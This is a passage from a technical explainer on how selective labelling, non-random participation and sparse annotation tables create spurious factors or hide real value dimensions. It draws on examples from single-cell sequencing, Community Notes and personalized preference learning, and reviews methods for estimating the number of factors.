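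Studies of single cells have a similar problem, because most genes in a cell have a recorded activity of zero. A zero can mean that the gene was inactive or that the equipment missed it, just as a yellow entry in the Polis table can mean a pass or an unseen comment. Hicks, Townes and colleagues (2017), in *Missing data and technical variability in single-cell RNA-sequencing experiments*, examined 118 cells from one tumour, processed on two sequencing instruments. There was no biological reason for the two sets to differ, but a clustering algorithm found two strong groups, and PCA showed that the instrument caused the split. The first principal component closely followed the share of genes detected in each cell.

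This is strong evidence because all the cells came from the same tumour. In most studies, processing and biology are harder to separate. In a study that had reported new cell types, Hicks and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 cells of one type came from the same batch, where the equipment had detected fewer genes, though the type might still be real. Across 888 cells from six people, *Characterizing and inferring quantitative cell cycle phase in single-cell RNA-seq data analysis* found that the share of genes detected accounted for 39% of the variation in the first component and 25% in the second.

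### Labels that annotators prefer to submit

A false dimension can also appear without any filling, if annotators submit some labels more readily than others. By the earlier formula, if the noise is normal with variance σ² and the chance of submitting a label y is proportional to e^(αy), submitted labels are too high by σ²α on average. This follows from their distribution, which for a true average of m is proportional to

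exp(−(y − m)² / 2σ² + αy)

Completing the square turns this, up to a constant factor, into

exp(−(y − m − σ²α)² / 2σ²)

The average shifts, but the variance stays the same. If α differs only between people or only between items, the row or column averages absorb the shift. But if α_ij = c_i d_j, where c_i depends on the annotator and d_j on the item, the shift is σ²c_i d_j, which has exactly the form of a preference factor.

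For example, suppose all the volunteers on a fact-checking platform judge notes in the same way, and their ratings of each note average 3 with a standard deviation of one point. Half of the volunteers support each of two parties. They are more likely to submit high ratings for notes that help their party and low ratings for notes that hurt it. If α is 0.5 for notes that help a volunteer's party, a volunteer who would rate such a note 4 is 1.65 times as likely to submit the rating as one who would rate it 3. If α is −0.5 for notes that hurt the party, the submitted ratings average 3.5 for notes that help it and 2.5 for notes that hurt it. A factor model fitted to the submitted ratings will show a partisan difference in how people judge notes, although the volunteers differ only in which ratings they submit.

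An analyst would not detect the mistake from the labels or the mask. The submitted ratings have the same spread as they would if opinions really differed. If the chance of submitting a rating is k e^(α(y − 3)), the average chance is k e^(α²σ²/2), which is the same for α = 0.5 and α = −0.5. The mask is therefore as even as a random one.

The formula is an approximation for real projects, partly because e^(αy) grows without limit while a probability can't exceed 1. A logistic curve avoids this problem and, with moderate selection, gives a shift of roughly σ²α(1 − p), where p is the propensity. This shift is almost as large as the formula's at a propensity of 2%, but only about half as large at 50% and about a tenth as large at 90%. The formula is therefore most accurate for sparse tables, where the distortion is also largest.

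It also works poorly near the ends of a rating scale. An answer that averages 4.8 out of 5 can't gain another half point, and because its ratings vary little, selective labelling shifts its average less. Even a constant α can then produce a weak false factor. An exponential curve is also the wrong shape when people skip middling labels instead of low ones.

For yes-or-no labels, the effect of selection can be calculated exactly. If people are e^α times as likely to submit a label when their answer is yes as when it is no, the odds of a yes among the submitted labels are e^α times the true odds. This adds α to the log-odds, which factor models for binary labels use their factors to model. With α = 0.5, a statement that half of the annotators would accept appears to have 62% support.

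### People who never join

False patterns can arise even if every participant labels every item, because the people who join may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the population values candour in a chatbot, half values kindness, and valuing one is independent of valuing the other. People who value neither see no reason to rate chatbot answers, so they don't join.

| Values | Share of the population | Share of participants |
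|---|---|---|
| Candour and kindness | 25% | 33% |
| Candour only | 25% | 33% |
| Kindness only | 25% | 33% |
| Neither | 25% | 0% |

Among participants who value candour, half also value kindness, but among those who don't value candour, everyone values kindness. Two-thirds of participants hold each value and one-third hold both, so the correlation is

(1/3 − 2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 1/3) = −0.5

In a PCA of the two values, an axis running from candour to kindness would account for 75% of the variation among participants, compared with 50% in the whole population. An analyst who keeps only this factor would describe a trade-off between candour and kindness, even though people in the population who value one are no less likely to value the other.

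Partial selection also creates a correlation. It is −0.17 if people who value neither join at half the rate of everyone else, and −0.33 if they join at a fifth of the rate.

### Which factors survive selection

Psychologists worked on this problem long before online annotation. In the 1930s, Godfrey Thomson studied how selecting people affects the factors found in ability tests, partly with Walter Ledermann. He had taken up factor analysis largely to improve how schools chose pupils for secondary education. *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951) has two chapters on selection, including a section on the appearance of a new factor.

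Thurstone (1945), in *The Effects of Selection in Factor Analysis*, reports that Thomson doubted whether factors could represent basic psychological processes. The conditions of selection partly determine the correlations between factors, and selecting on several variables can add "incidental factors". Thurstone was less pessimistic, arguing that selection changes only the correlations between the main factors, not their meaning. He argued that the incidental factors reflect the conditions of a particular experiment and don't recur in the same way.

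Meredith (1964), in *Notes on Factorial Invariance*, derived conditions under which the loadings stay the same. If everyone labels every item, the covariances between items have the form

Σ = G Φ Gᵀ + Ψ

where G holds the items' loadings, Φ the variances and covariances of people's positions, and Ψ the noise. Selecting people by their positions changes Φ, but someone with a given position still labels the items in the same way on average, so G remains valid. In the example of candour and kindness, the correlation in Φ changes from 0 to −0.5, but the loadings don't change.

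Meredith's first condition is that selection doesn't act directly on the observed variables, which here are the labels in the table. Suppose a project asks applicants to rate two unrelated items and admits those whose total is above average. If the ratings are independent and normally distributed, their correlation among the people admitted is −0.47, because someone who rated one item low must have rated the other high to get in. If the project keeps these ratings in its table, the selection adds a factor on which the two items have opposite loadings. The second condition is that selection doesn't reduce the rank, as it would if everyone admitted had the same position on a factor.

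Even when both conditions hold, the loadings aren't unique, because the axes can still be changed. Meredith shows that if an analyst can find a simple structure, in which each item typically loads on only a few factors, in one selected group, the same structure can be found in any other. If some answers test only candour and others only kindness, an analyst who allows correlated factors can therefore recover both values. PCA requires uncorrelated axes, so it would report the trade-off instead. Many chatbot answers involve both values, which makes a simple structure harder to find.

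Thurstone's argument therefore supports cautious claims about loadings, but Thomson's concern applies to much of what people want to learn from preference data. The main axis of disagreement and the apparent trade-offs between values both depend on Φ, which depends on who joined.

These results also assume that everyone in the selected group answers every item. In a sparse table, the covariance between two items is usually computed from the people who labelled both, and those people differ from pair to pair. With one real factor, the covariance is g_j g_k φ_jk, where φ_jk is the variance of positions among the people who labelled items j and k. This is another cell-by-cell product, so it can add factors.

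Suppose that positions on a single political axis have a variance of 1 among people who label two economic items or two cultural ones. People who label one of each are mostly moderates, and their positions have a variance of 0.2. If all the loadings are equal, the table of covariances has a second factor two-thirds as strong as the first, even with no missing labels filled in. The single axis then looks like separate economic and cultural ones.

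### Items chosen because they divide people

Choosing items can have a similar effect to choosing people. Thurstone showed that adding tests that are linear combinations of tests already in a set creates incidental factors. In an annotation project, for example, people might rate each answer for accuracy and tone, and give an overall score that is the average of the two. A mistake in the accuracy rating then also changes the overall score, so the two are correlated for a reason unrelated to anyone's values. According to Thurstone, such additions don't disturb an existing simple structure unless there are so many incidental factors that the common ones become indeterminate.

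A more serious problem arises when analysts pick items because they separate two groups. *‘Highly-Informative’ Genetic Markers Can Bias Conclusions* (2025) warns that choosing genetic markers this way can produce structure where none exists. The same would happen with opinions. Suppose two arbitrary groups of 50 people each answer 1,000 statements by tossing a coin. On the 20 statements where the groups happen to differ most, the average gap will be about 27 percentage points. If the analyst scores everyone on those 20, the group averages will be about two and a half standard deviations apart.

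This calculation uses the same answers to choose the statements and to compare the groups. New answers to the chosen statements would show no difference between the groups beyond chance. Later votes are therefore a partial check on earlier ones when Polis gives priority to comments with high loadings, but the early votes that helped a comment gain priority stay in the table.

### Fitting only the labelled cells

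Many current methods do not fill gaps. Matrix completion and embedding models such as LoRe minimise error only on the labels or comparisons they have, which largely removes the problem of false factors created by filled cells. In the spending example, a model that minimises the expected error on the labelled cells plus a nuclear-norm penalty correctly finds one factor. If the cross-topic labels agree with the rest, splitting that factor would not improve the fit.

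An exception occurs when nobody labels statements on the other topic. The nuclear norm then leaves the empty cells undetermined, as in the earlier example of two annotators with no shared items. An algorithm that starts with zeros in those cells would return two equally strong topic factors, the same error that filling them with zeros or averages would produce.

Fitting only the labelled cells doesn't correct labels that selection has already shifted. In the fact-checking platform example, a model that perfectly reproduces the submitted ratings of 3.5 and 2.5 also reproduces the false partisan factor. Fitting only the labelled cells also can't add the people who care about neither candour nor kindness, because they have no row in the table. Testing on held-out labels from the same people won't reveal either problem, because the false pattern improves predictions of those labels too.

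## How can selective labelling hide a real value dimension?

A hidden dimension is a factor of the complete matrix that an analyst can't recover from the labelled cells. The small table at the beginning had one, since its eight labels fit a model in which people differ only in leniency. Expanding the product of a position and a loading around their averages, f̄ and ḡ, shows where such a factor goes:

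f_i g_j = f̄ḡ + f̄(g_j − ḡ) + (f_i − f̄)ḡ + (f_i − f̄)(g_j − ḡ)

The first term is part of the overall average, the second is part of the item averages, and the third is part of the annotators' leniency. Only the remaining term needs a preference factor. That term is zero if all the annotators have the same position or all the items have the same loading. Even if both vary, it can be hard to detect when people label only certain combinations of annotator and item.

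### Labelling one's own side

Suppose two equal camps each favour half of the items. Everyone labels their own side's items +1 and the other side's −1. In the complete table, every annotator and every item averages zero, and one factor accounts for everything. If a share h of the labels falls on own-side items, the average label is h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1. Every squared label is 1, so the variance left to show disagreement is

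1 − (2h − 1)² = 4h(1 − h)

This is 1 when h is 50%, 0.36 when h is 90%, and zero when everyone labels only their own side.

A penalised model adds λ times the sum of all squared positions and loadings to its squared error. Averages are cheap by comparison, because one number can raise the prediction for a whole column or the whole table. Let each annotator give n labels and each item receive m, and let the fitted factor move labels by x points instead of the true one point. With the best overall average, the squared error per label is 4h(1 − h)(1 − x)², and the smallest possible penalty per label is 2λx/√(nm). The sum is lowest at

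x = 1 − λ / (4h(1 − h)√(nm))

or at zero if this expression is negative. The table assumes a penalty that shrinks the factor by a third when the labels are evenly divided. The 60,000-label project would need a penalty of about this strength to avoid fitting noise with a standard deviation of one point.

| Labels on own-side items | Average label | Variance left | Size of the fitted factor (true size 1) |
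|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 95%, the model has no factor and predicts a label of 0.9 in every cell, including those where the annotator would give −1. If the project also contains items that everyone likes, whose labels average 1, the divisive items seem almost as good, although their true average is zero. Their estimated quality includes approval that came from choosing sympathetic annotators.

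Labels on the other side's items restore the factor because they contain the missing disapproval. An annotator with 40 labels and an own-side share of 90% has four such labels. Replacing four own-side labels with cross-side ones lowers the share to 80% and raises the fitted factor from 0.07 to 0.48. Doubling everyone's labels while keeping the share at 90%, and adjusting the penalty to the noise, would raise the factor only to about 0.35. At an own-side share of 100%, more labels don't help because the two camps form disconnected groups.

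The variance formula gives the same result for h and 1 − h, so the factor is just as hidden when people mostly label the other side's items. The divisive items then seem bad instead of good.

### Recruiting people who are alike

A factor can also disappear when annotators label randomly selected items, if the project recruits annotators from a narrow group. The factor contributes g_j² Var(f) to the variance of item j's labels, where g_j is the item's loading and Var(f) is the variance of annotators' positions on the factor. If the recruits hold similar positions, Var(f) is small and so is the contribution. Psychologists call this loss of variance through selection "range restriction".

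Suppose positions in the population are normally distributed, positions and noise each have a variance of 1, and two items both have a loading of 1. Their labels correlate at 0.50 in the whole population. If the project recruits only from the top half of positions, the variance of positions falls to 0.36 and the correlation to 0.27. Recruiting only from the top quarter reduces them to 0.24 and 0.19. The loadings remain valid, as Meredith showed, but the factor accounts for much less of the disagreement.

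If annotators fall into two camps at +1 and −1, and a share q of the pool belongs to one camp, the pool's variance is 4q(1 − q). A pool that is 90% progressive and 10% conservative therefore has a variance of 0.36, the same as labels that fall on the annotators' own side 90% of the time. But in this pool the item averages shift in opposite directions, to 0.8 for progressive items and −0.8 for conservative ones. If the whole pool is progressive, the item averages absorb the factor completely, and an analyst would conclude that the annotators agree about quality and that progressive answers are better.

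Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies what kind of user population a system needs in order to learn personal preferences efficiently. As in LoRe, a user's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of J features that everyone shares, and λ_i lists user i's weights. The system learns the features and weights from choices among answers. Its regret in a round is the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked answer isn't their favourite.

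Kang defines "user diversity" by comparing the true features with alternatives that would lead to worse recommendations. The users' weights must make each such alternative measurably different from the truth, even when it assigns users almost the same weights. A simpler sufficient condition is that the matrix E[λ_i λ_iᵀ], averaged over users, has full rank, which requires at least J users with linearly independent weights. This condition fails if, for example, nobody in the pool gives any weight to brevity.

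The paper proves that if user diversity holds, a system that always relies on its current best estimate has bounded total regret. It also proves that if user diversity fails, every learning method in a broad class has a worst-case total regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. That lower bound doubles between a thousand and a million rounds. Learning would be slower, but recovery would still be possible, because a total that grows logarithmically averages close to zero per round over a long run.

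The second theorem may never apply. Both theorems assume that the set of possible models is suitably bounded and that each user's favourite answer beats the others by a fixed margin. Under the same assumptions, but without mentioning diversity, Kang proves that expected regret falls exponentially with the number of labels when users and answers are drawn at random. The proof shows that the fit of any model causing substantial regret differs from that of the true model by at least a minimum amount. According to one of the paper's lemmas, such a difference implies user diversity. If the proof and the lemma are both correct, the assumptions already guarantee diversity, and the condition for the lower bound can't occur.

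The simulations don't settle this because every population in them is diverse. In the online experiment, ten users had preferences over ten features, and the total regret levelled off in each of three runs of 400,000 rounds. In one run, it was 37,805 after both 200,000 and 400,000 rounds.

The full-rank condition is also weaker than what a study of disagreement needs. If everyone values accuracy equally, a system can learn from their choices that accuracy matters, because their weights on it are nonzero. But those weights have zero variance, so accuracy won't appear as a dimension on which people differ. The theorems also cover only a fixed set of users. If none of those users care about brevity, a system could serve them perfectly well without learning what brevity is, and then fail a new user who does care about it.

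### Avoiding the items that show a difference

Even a diverse pool can't reveal a value if people skip the items on which it matters. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 items in the 60,000-label project concern religion, and a religious factor affects only those. With random assignment, they receive about 6,000 labels, or 30 per item, and fewer than 2% of annotators label none of them. If everyone is a tenth as likely to label a religious item as any other, the 200 items receive about 660 labels, or 3.3 per item, and around 64% of annotators label none of them.

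A test on held-out labels would undervalue the neglected factor, as in the earlier example of politics and tone. If this factor moves labels on religious items by one point, including it could reduce the squared error by 0.10 over the complete table, but by at most 0.011 on the held-out labels. An analyst might reasonably decide that such a small gain doesn't justify another factor.

Avoiding some items hides a value less if that value also affects other items. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, provide indirect evidence from Community Notes. They fitted two factors to 212.9 million ratings and interpret the first as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Notes about COVID and Ukraine had the most extreme average positions on the second factor. In a separate test, they learned raters' positions from 45.9 million ratings on eight topics other than COVID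 and Ukraine and held those positions fixed. They then estimated the COVID notes' factors from half of the ratings on those notes and predicted the other half.

On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for COVID notes was 0.384 with averages alone, 0.335 with one factor and 0.271 with two. The second factor learned from other subjects therefore improved predictions for these notes more than the first did. The result was similar for the Ukraine notes.

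The meaning of that second factor is less certain, because its correlations with the two factors from the full data were only −0.26 and 0.26. A second rater dimension evidently carried over to the missing topics, but the test doesn't show that it was trust in institutions. The test also simulates missing topics but not people's reasons for avoiding them, since people had willingly rated the missing notes.

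### How Community Notes separates quality from viewpoint

Community Notes has to tell whether people like a note because it is helpful or because it suits their politics. Its basic model is the factor model from the beginning with K = 1, which Wojcik and colleagues write as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

where i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint, and f_u and f_n are the rater's position and the note's loading. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". According to Truong and colleagues, the basic rule publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. X's full system adds further models and filters.

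The model minimises

Σ(rating − prediction)² + 0.15(μ² + Σi_u² + Σi_n²) + 0.03(Σf_u² + Σf_n²)

The penalty on the averages is five times the penalty on the factor. Wojcik and colleagues chose this so that a note needs support from raters with different positions to get a high i_n. Suppose all of a note's raters share the position f and rate it δ points above what their leniency and the overall average predict. The model can explain the surplus by the note's quality, by its viewpoint or by both. If the positions are fixed and the model has to match the ratings, the cheapest combination assigns quality a share of

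i_n / δ = 1 / (1 + 5f²)

For raters at a position of 1, quality gets 17% of the surplus. At 0.5 it gets 44%, and at 0.2 it gets 83%. The heavier penalty therefore protects well against one-sided support only when the model has identified the raters as partisan. If everyone rates only their own side's notes, their partisanship can't be estimated from the ratings, and the overall average absorbs the approval, with the penalty applying to just that one number.

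New raters present the same difficulty. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the penalty keeps a new rater's position near zero until they have rated enough notes, so the model treats them as neutral. With the factor held fixed, the estimate of a note's quality is

i_n = Σ(rating − μ − i_u − f_u f_n) / (number of ratings + 0.15)

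Suppose the overall average is 0.5, and ten raters of average leniency rate a note 1 only because they share its viewpoint, which adds 0.5 to their ratings. If the model attributes that 0.5 to the shared viewpoint, i_n is zero. If it places all ten raters at zero on the viewpoint dimension, i_n is 10 × 0.5 / 10.15 = 0.49, which is above the threshold for publication.

Which notes a person rates can matter more than how many. If the loadings and averages are known, ten ratings of notes with loadings of 0.5 or −0.5 recover 99% of a rater's position on average, while ten ratings of notes with loadings of 0.05 or −0.05 recover only 45%. A committed partisan who rates only notes with small loadings, such as notes about scams, could therefore look like a moderate. Estimates from ten of these small-loading notes are also noisy. With a noise of 0.3 per rating, the typical random error is 0.9 for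 someone whose true position is 1.

Andreou and Sirivianos found signs of this in the real data. All 1.07 million raters in their fit formed one central mass on the left–right factor. Two camps appeared only among people with at least 50 ratings. The bimodality coefficient, for which values above 0.555 suggest two peaks, was 0.378 for all raters, 0.597 for those with at least 50 ratings and 0.641 for those with more than 100.

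They attribute the cluster of raters near zero to the penalty on raters with few ratings. But everyone in the fit had at least ten ratings, and for a rater with ten ratings of notes with a typical loading of about 0.39, the penalty would pull their position only 2% closer to zero. Some of the people in the middle may instead have rated mostly uncontroversial notes, or may really be moderates. Strong partisans may also rate more notes.

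### A second factor behind the first

A one-dimensional model can miss a second dimension even when everyone rates every item. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) on legislatures. When parties are strongly polarised, votes follow the party split, so one dimension fits them well even if legislators disagree on several separate issues.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X's designers kept the factor one-dimensional to avoid overfitting to what was then a small group of contributors. Goyal and colleagues still see a risk in adding factors, because a typical rater rates less than 1% of the notes, and those notes aren't a random sample. The extra factors might therefore fit noise.

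Keeping only one factor can also hide a real division among raters. Suppose left-wing and right-wing raters react to a note in the same way, but people who trust institutions find it helpful and those who don't find it unhelpful. A left–right factor can't represent this division, so the note looks like one with mediocre ratings and little political slant. Andreou and Sirivianos examined the notes that had at least 100 ratings and divided left and right least. They found that X had published 71.5% of the fifth closest to neutral on their second factor and 11.7% of the fifth furthest from neutral.

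The missing factor didn't necessarily cause the difference in publication. These notes also had a low i_n in the two-factor model, so they would still have failed the current rule, and some may be less helpful. But the one-factor model loses the information that one group of raters found them helpful.

### Simulated ratings of notes

Truong and colleagues tested X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings, for which they knew every note's true helpfulness and slant. In the first test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the raters and notes didn't form separate political camps. The algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the notes that met the criteria, an error they call suppression. Of the notes it published, 7.0% didn't meet the criteria, an error they call pollution.

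The second set of tests had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, but only 1,839,726 ratings, so 0.86% of the cells were filled. The average note had 92 ratings instead of 2,000. Some notes and raters had many more ratings than others, as in the real data. Suppression was now above 40% in all conditions according to the paper's results section, although its discussion gives 30–40% for the baseline.

The empty cells may not explain the whole increase, because the two tests also used different notes. The standard deviation of the notes' true helpfulness was 0.25 in the first test and 0.5 in the second. The wider spread places fewer notes close to the threshold of 0.4, which should make errors less common. But ratings can't go below 0 or above 1, so an additive model represents very good and very bad notes less accurately. Separating these effects would require a test with the same notes and fewer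 ratings.

The baseline included no selection by viewpoint, so such selection can't explain why it was high. Truong and colleagues added this selection separately, using the index described earlier, which equals 2h − 1 in the example of the two camps. Suppression and pollution both rose when raters chose notes from their own side and fell when they chose notes from the other side, though suppression remained high even then.

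The last result differs from the calculation for two camps, in which labelling only the other side hides the factor as completely as labelling only one's own. Truong and colleagues consider it consistent with the idea that the algorithm works better when raters come from across the divide. Yet at an index of −1, each note still has raters from one side only. Pollution may have fallen simply because hostile raters give slanted notes lower ratings, making them less likely to pass the threshold, but this wouldn't explain why suppression also fell.

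The simulation and the calculation also measure different things. Suppression and pollution count notes on the wrong side of a publication threshold, not errors in the recovered factor. A model could recover every rater's position and still publish too few notes because it underestimates the notes' helpfulness. It could also fail to recover the factor and still make few publication mistakes if most notes have little slant.

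## How can the number of value dimensions be estimated?

A factor model fits the labelled cells better with every factor added, even one that captures only noise, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. The usual rules compare each factor with what noise alone would produce, add a penalty for each factor, or test whether it helps predict held-out labels. When labels are missing at random, these rules mainly miss factors that are too weak to detect, but when labelling is selective, they can also count factors that look strong but don't exist.

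### The weakest factor that random labels can reveal

The simplest rule is an eigenvalue threshold. The analyst subtracts the averages, puts a zero in each empty cell and computes the covariance between every pair of items. The eigenvalues of this covariance matrix are the variances along the table's principal components. If the labels contain only noise with variance σ², each item has a variance of pσ², where p is the share of filled cells. Some eigenvalues will still be larger than others by chance. Random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large random tables, puts the largest at about

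pσ²(1 + √γ)²

where γ is the number of items divided by the number of annotators. In the 60,000-label project, γ is 2,000 / 1,500 = 1.33, so noise alone produces eigenvalues up to 4.6 times the average.

Now add one factor with loadings g_j, scaled so that annotators' positions have a variance of 1. Its strength ρ is the sum of the squared loadings. The factor makes an annotator's labels on two items move together, but this shows only if both labels exist, which happens with probability p². The expected covariance between items j and k is therefore p²g_j g_k. Noise needs only one label, so it still adds pσ² to each item's variance. If the factor is spread over many items, its variance relative to the noise is

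s = p²ρ / (pσ²) = pρ/σ²

The factor's eigenvalue rises above the noise only if s exceeds √γ. In the 60,000-label project, ρ/σ² must therefore exceed 1.155 / 0.02, or about 58. If the factor's variance is spread evenly over the 2,000 items, it must be at least 2.9% of the noise variance on each item. If the noise has a standard deviation of one rating point, the factor must move a typical label by at least 0.17 points. For m annotators, n items and N labels, the factor's minimum variance per item, as a share of the noise variance, is √(mn) / N.

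Ipsen and Hansen (2019), in *Phase transition in PCA with missing data*, derive the same limit for probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA that can work from the observed cells alone. They also calculate how closely the learned loadings match the true ones above the limit. The squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, is

R² = (s² − γ) / (γs + s²)

and it is zero whenever s is below √γ. The table applies this formula to the 60,000-label project, with a noise of one rating point.

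| Typical effect of the factor on a label | s | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.20 points | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 points | 2.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 points | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 points | 6.4 | 0.80 |

A factor just above the detection limit has loadings that are mostly noise, so an analyst who names it after its highest-loading items would probably name it wrongly.

Ipsen and Hansen tested the formula on simulated tables with 2,000 samples, 3,000 variables and two factors, one four times as strong as the other. The formula predicted that the weaker factor would vanish when 76% of the cells were empty and the stronger one when 94% were, and the simulations followed the predicted curves closely. The formula also fitted photographs of faces and of clothing well. It fitted poorly on a collection of recipes that recorded only whether each ingredient was present, and with 80% of the cells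 missing the method learned nothing from the recipes. Ipsen and Hansen suspect unequal noise was the cause, since some ingredients appeared in only one recipe. Annotation data with yes-or-no labels and many one-sided items resemble the recipes more than the faces.

Ipsen and Hansen show that missing labels do more harm than a proportional cut in the number of annotators. Keeping only 2% of the annotators would leave 30 people who each label all 2,000 items. They would supply the same 60,000 labels as the project has with 98% of its labels missing, but the limit would be 0.06 points instead of 0.17. Weaker factors could be detected because all 30 people's labels can be compared with one another. However, 30 people may not represent the population, and the project would learn the positions of only those 30.

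For yes-or-no labels, the equivalent noise variance is at least 4, so the limit rises to about 0.34 in log-odds. A factor at this limit raises the probability of a yes from 50% to 58%.

### Thresholds that adapt to the gaps

The formula for the largest noise eigenvalue assumes that every item has the same coverage. Zeng, Zeng and Zhu (2026), in *Missingness-Adaptive Factor Identification in High-Dimensional Data*, remove this assumption with a method they call the Missingness-Adaptive Thresholding Estimator (MATE). When items also differ in how noisy their labels are, it works as follows:

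1. Estimate each item's coverage, and compute the eigenvalues of the zero-filled table.
2. Estimate the average noise and how much it varies between items, leaving out the largest eigenvalues.
3. Simulate tables of pure noise with the same coverage (500 of them in the paper's experiments), and take a high percentile of their largest eigenvalues as the threshold.
4. Count the real eigenvalues above the threshold, re-estimate the noise with that count, and repeat until the count stops changing.

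Zeng and colleagues prove that MATE counts the detectable factors correctly as the table grows, if the gaps are missing completely at random (MCAR). Coverage may differ between groups of items or between groups of people.

In simulations with 500 variables, 1,000 samples and five factors, MATE estimated 5.02 factors on average when the table was complete and 4.40 when only 30% of the cells were filled. A cross-validation method estimated 3.07 and 1.00. For methods that need a complete table, the estimates depended heavily on how the gaps were filled. One of these methods looks for the last large drop between successive eigenvalues. When half of the variables had 50% coverage and there were again five factors, it estimated 0.87 factors after the gaps were filled with zeros and 8.00, the maximum allowed, after they were filled using a factor model.

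These results seem to conflict with the detection limit. Zeng and colleagues even state that uniform gaps do not alter which factors are identifiable, whereas the limit above rises from 1.155 to 58 when 98% of the cells are empty. The difference comes from how widely each factor is spread. They derive their statement for a diagonal covariance matrix, in which no two items are correlated. A "factor" in such a matrix is a single item whose labels vary more than the others. Its variance needs only one label to show up, so gaps shrink it by p, the same as the noise, and the ratio stays the same. For a factor spread evenly over k items, the ratio is

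s = (ρ/σ²) × (p + (1 − p)/k)

This equals ρ/σ² when k = 1, as in the paper, and is close to pρ/σ² when k is in the thousands. Value dimensions are interesting because they connect many items, so the second case is the relevant one.

The simulated factors were presumably concentrated too. In the hardest model, with 1,000 variables and 500 samples, MATE counted 3.56 of the five factors at 30% coverage. If those factors had been spread evenly, s would have been at most 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, below the limit of √2 ≈ 1.41, so none of them would have been detectable. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how MATE would count value dimensions in a table that is 2% full.

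A factor concentrated in a few items can also inflate the count. Suppose one factor affects only five of the 2,000 items and makes their labels three times as variable as the rest. With 2% coverage, hardly anyone labels more than one of the five, so their shared pattern is almost undetectable. But each item's own variance exceeds the limit, so a simple threshold would count five factors instead of one. Allowing the noise to differ between items, as in the steps above, should reduce this error.

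Even with MCAR gaps, uneven coverage can make a factor undetectable. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, three factors are detectable in the complete table, but only two are when half of the items have 40% coverage and the rest have 90%. MATE then counted fewer than three in 99% of simulations, which was correct because it estimates the number of detectable factors.

### Comparing with shuffled tables

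Parallel analysis gets its threshold from the data. *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models* (Chen and Li, 2020) cites Horn (1965) for the method. In the common shuffling version, the analyst shuffles each item's column so that its labels go to random annotators, recomputes the eigenvalues, and repeats this a few hundred times. Shuffling preserves each item's average and spread but breaks any connection between items. The first factor counts if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the largest eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. The second is compared with the second-largest eigenvalues in the same way, and so on.

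The method assumes that, without factors, any annotator could have given any label in a column. Differences in leniency violate this assumption, so the analyst has to subtract each annotator's average first. Strong factors can also obscure weak ones, because the shuffled tables keep the variance that a strong factor added, and this variance then counts as noise. If a political factor moves every label by one point and the noise is also one point, the total variance doubles, and the limit for a second factor rises from 0.17 to 0.24 points. Removing the first factor before testing for the second largely avoids this problem.

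If the analyst fills the empty cells of a sparse table with zeros and shuffles whole columns, the zeros move too, and each shuffled table loses the structure of the mask. Any pattern in the real mask then looks like a factor. In the earlier example, where everyone agrees with everything but prefers to label their own topic, the false factor had a singular value of about 28. The shuffled tables would produce values of up to about 12, so parallel analysis would accept the false factor.

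### Charging a penalty for each factor

An information criterion adds a penalty for each factor to a measure of how badly the model fits, and the analyst picks the number of factors with the lowest total. Bai and Ng proposed several such criteria for complete tables. In one of them, as Zeng and colleagues restate it, the total for K factors is

log V(K) + K × ((m + n) / mn) × log(mn / (m + n))

where V(K) is the average squared error. To apply it to tables with gaps, Zeng and colleagues computed V(K) from the observed cells but left the penalty unchanged.

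This is a problem in very sparse tables. By a rough calculation, the factor that best fits pure noise lowers the squared error on the labelled cells by a fraction (√m + √n)² / N. In the 60,000-label project that is 12%, which reduces log V by 0.12, while the penalty for an extra factor is only 0.008. The selected number of factors would therefore be whatever maximum the analyst had set. Replacing mn with the number of labels raises the penalty to 0.17, which is enough to prevent this.

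Zeng and colleagues' simulations show signs of the same problem in much fuller tables. In 250 × 250 tables with five true factors, a closely related criterion of Bai and Ng's gave an estimate of 2.22 factors with complete data and 4.06 with about half of the cells empty. Losing data brought the estimate closer to five, probably because noise became easier to fit while the penalty stayed the same.

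Chen and Li's criterion is better suited to annotation data, because it works for yes-or-no labels and its penalty depends on how many labels there are. They minimise

−2 × log-likelihood + K × max(m, n) × log(N / max(m, n))

and prove that this gives the right number of factors as the table grows, under conditions on the factors' strength and the propensities. The simplest version of the theorem requires every propensity to stay above a fixed positive level. On a complete personality questionnaire that Eysenck and colleagues had designed to measure three traits, the criterion would ideally select three factors, and it did so in Chen and Li's application.

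In the 60,000-label project, each factor adds a penalty of 2,000 × log 30 = 6,802. A factor fitted to pure noise would improve the first term by roughly (√1,500 + √2,000)² = 6,964, so the criterion could easily accept one or more false factors even if the gaps were random. With 80 labels from each annotator, the penalty rises to 8,189 while the gain from noise stays about the same. The proof applies to very large tables, and 40 labels per person may be too few to rely on it.

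Chen and Li's basic model includes an average for each item but not for each annotator, so differences in annotators' leniency would count as a factor. They note that the model can include a term for each annotator, and an analyst looking for value dimensions should add it.

### Predicting held-out labels

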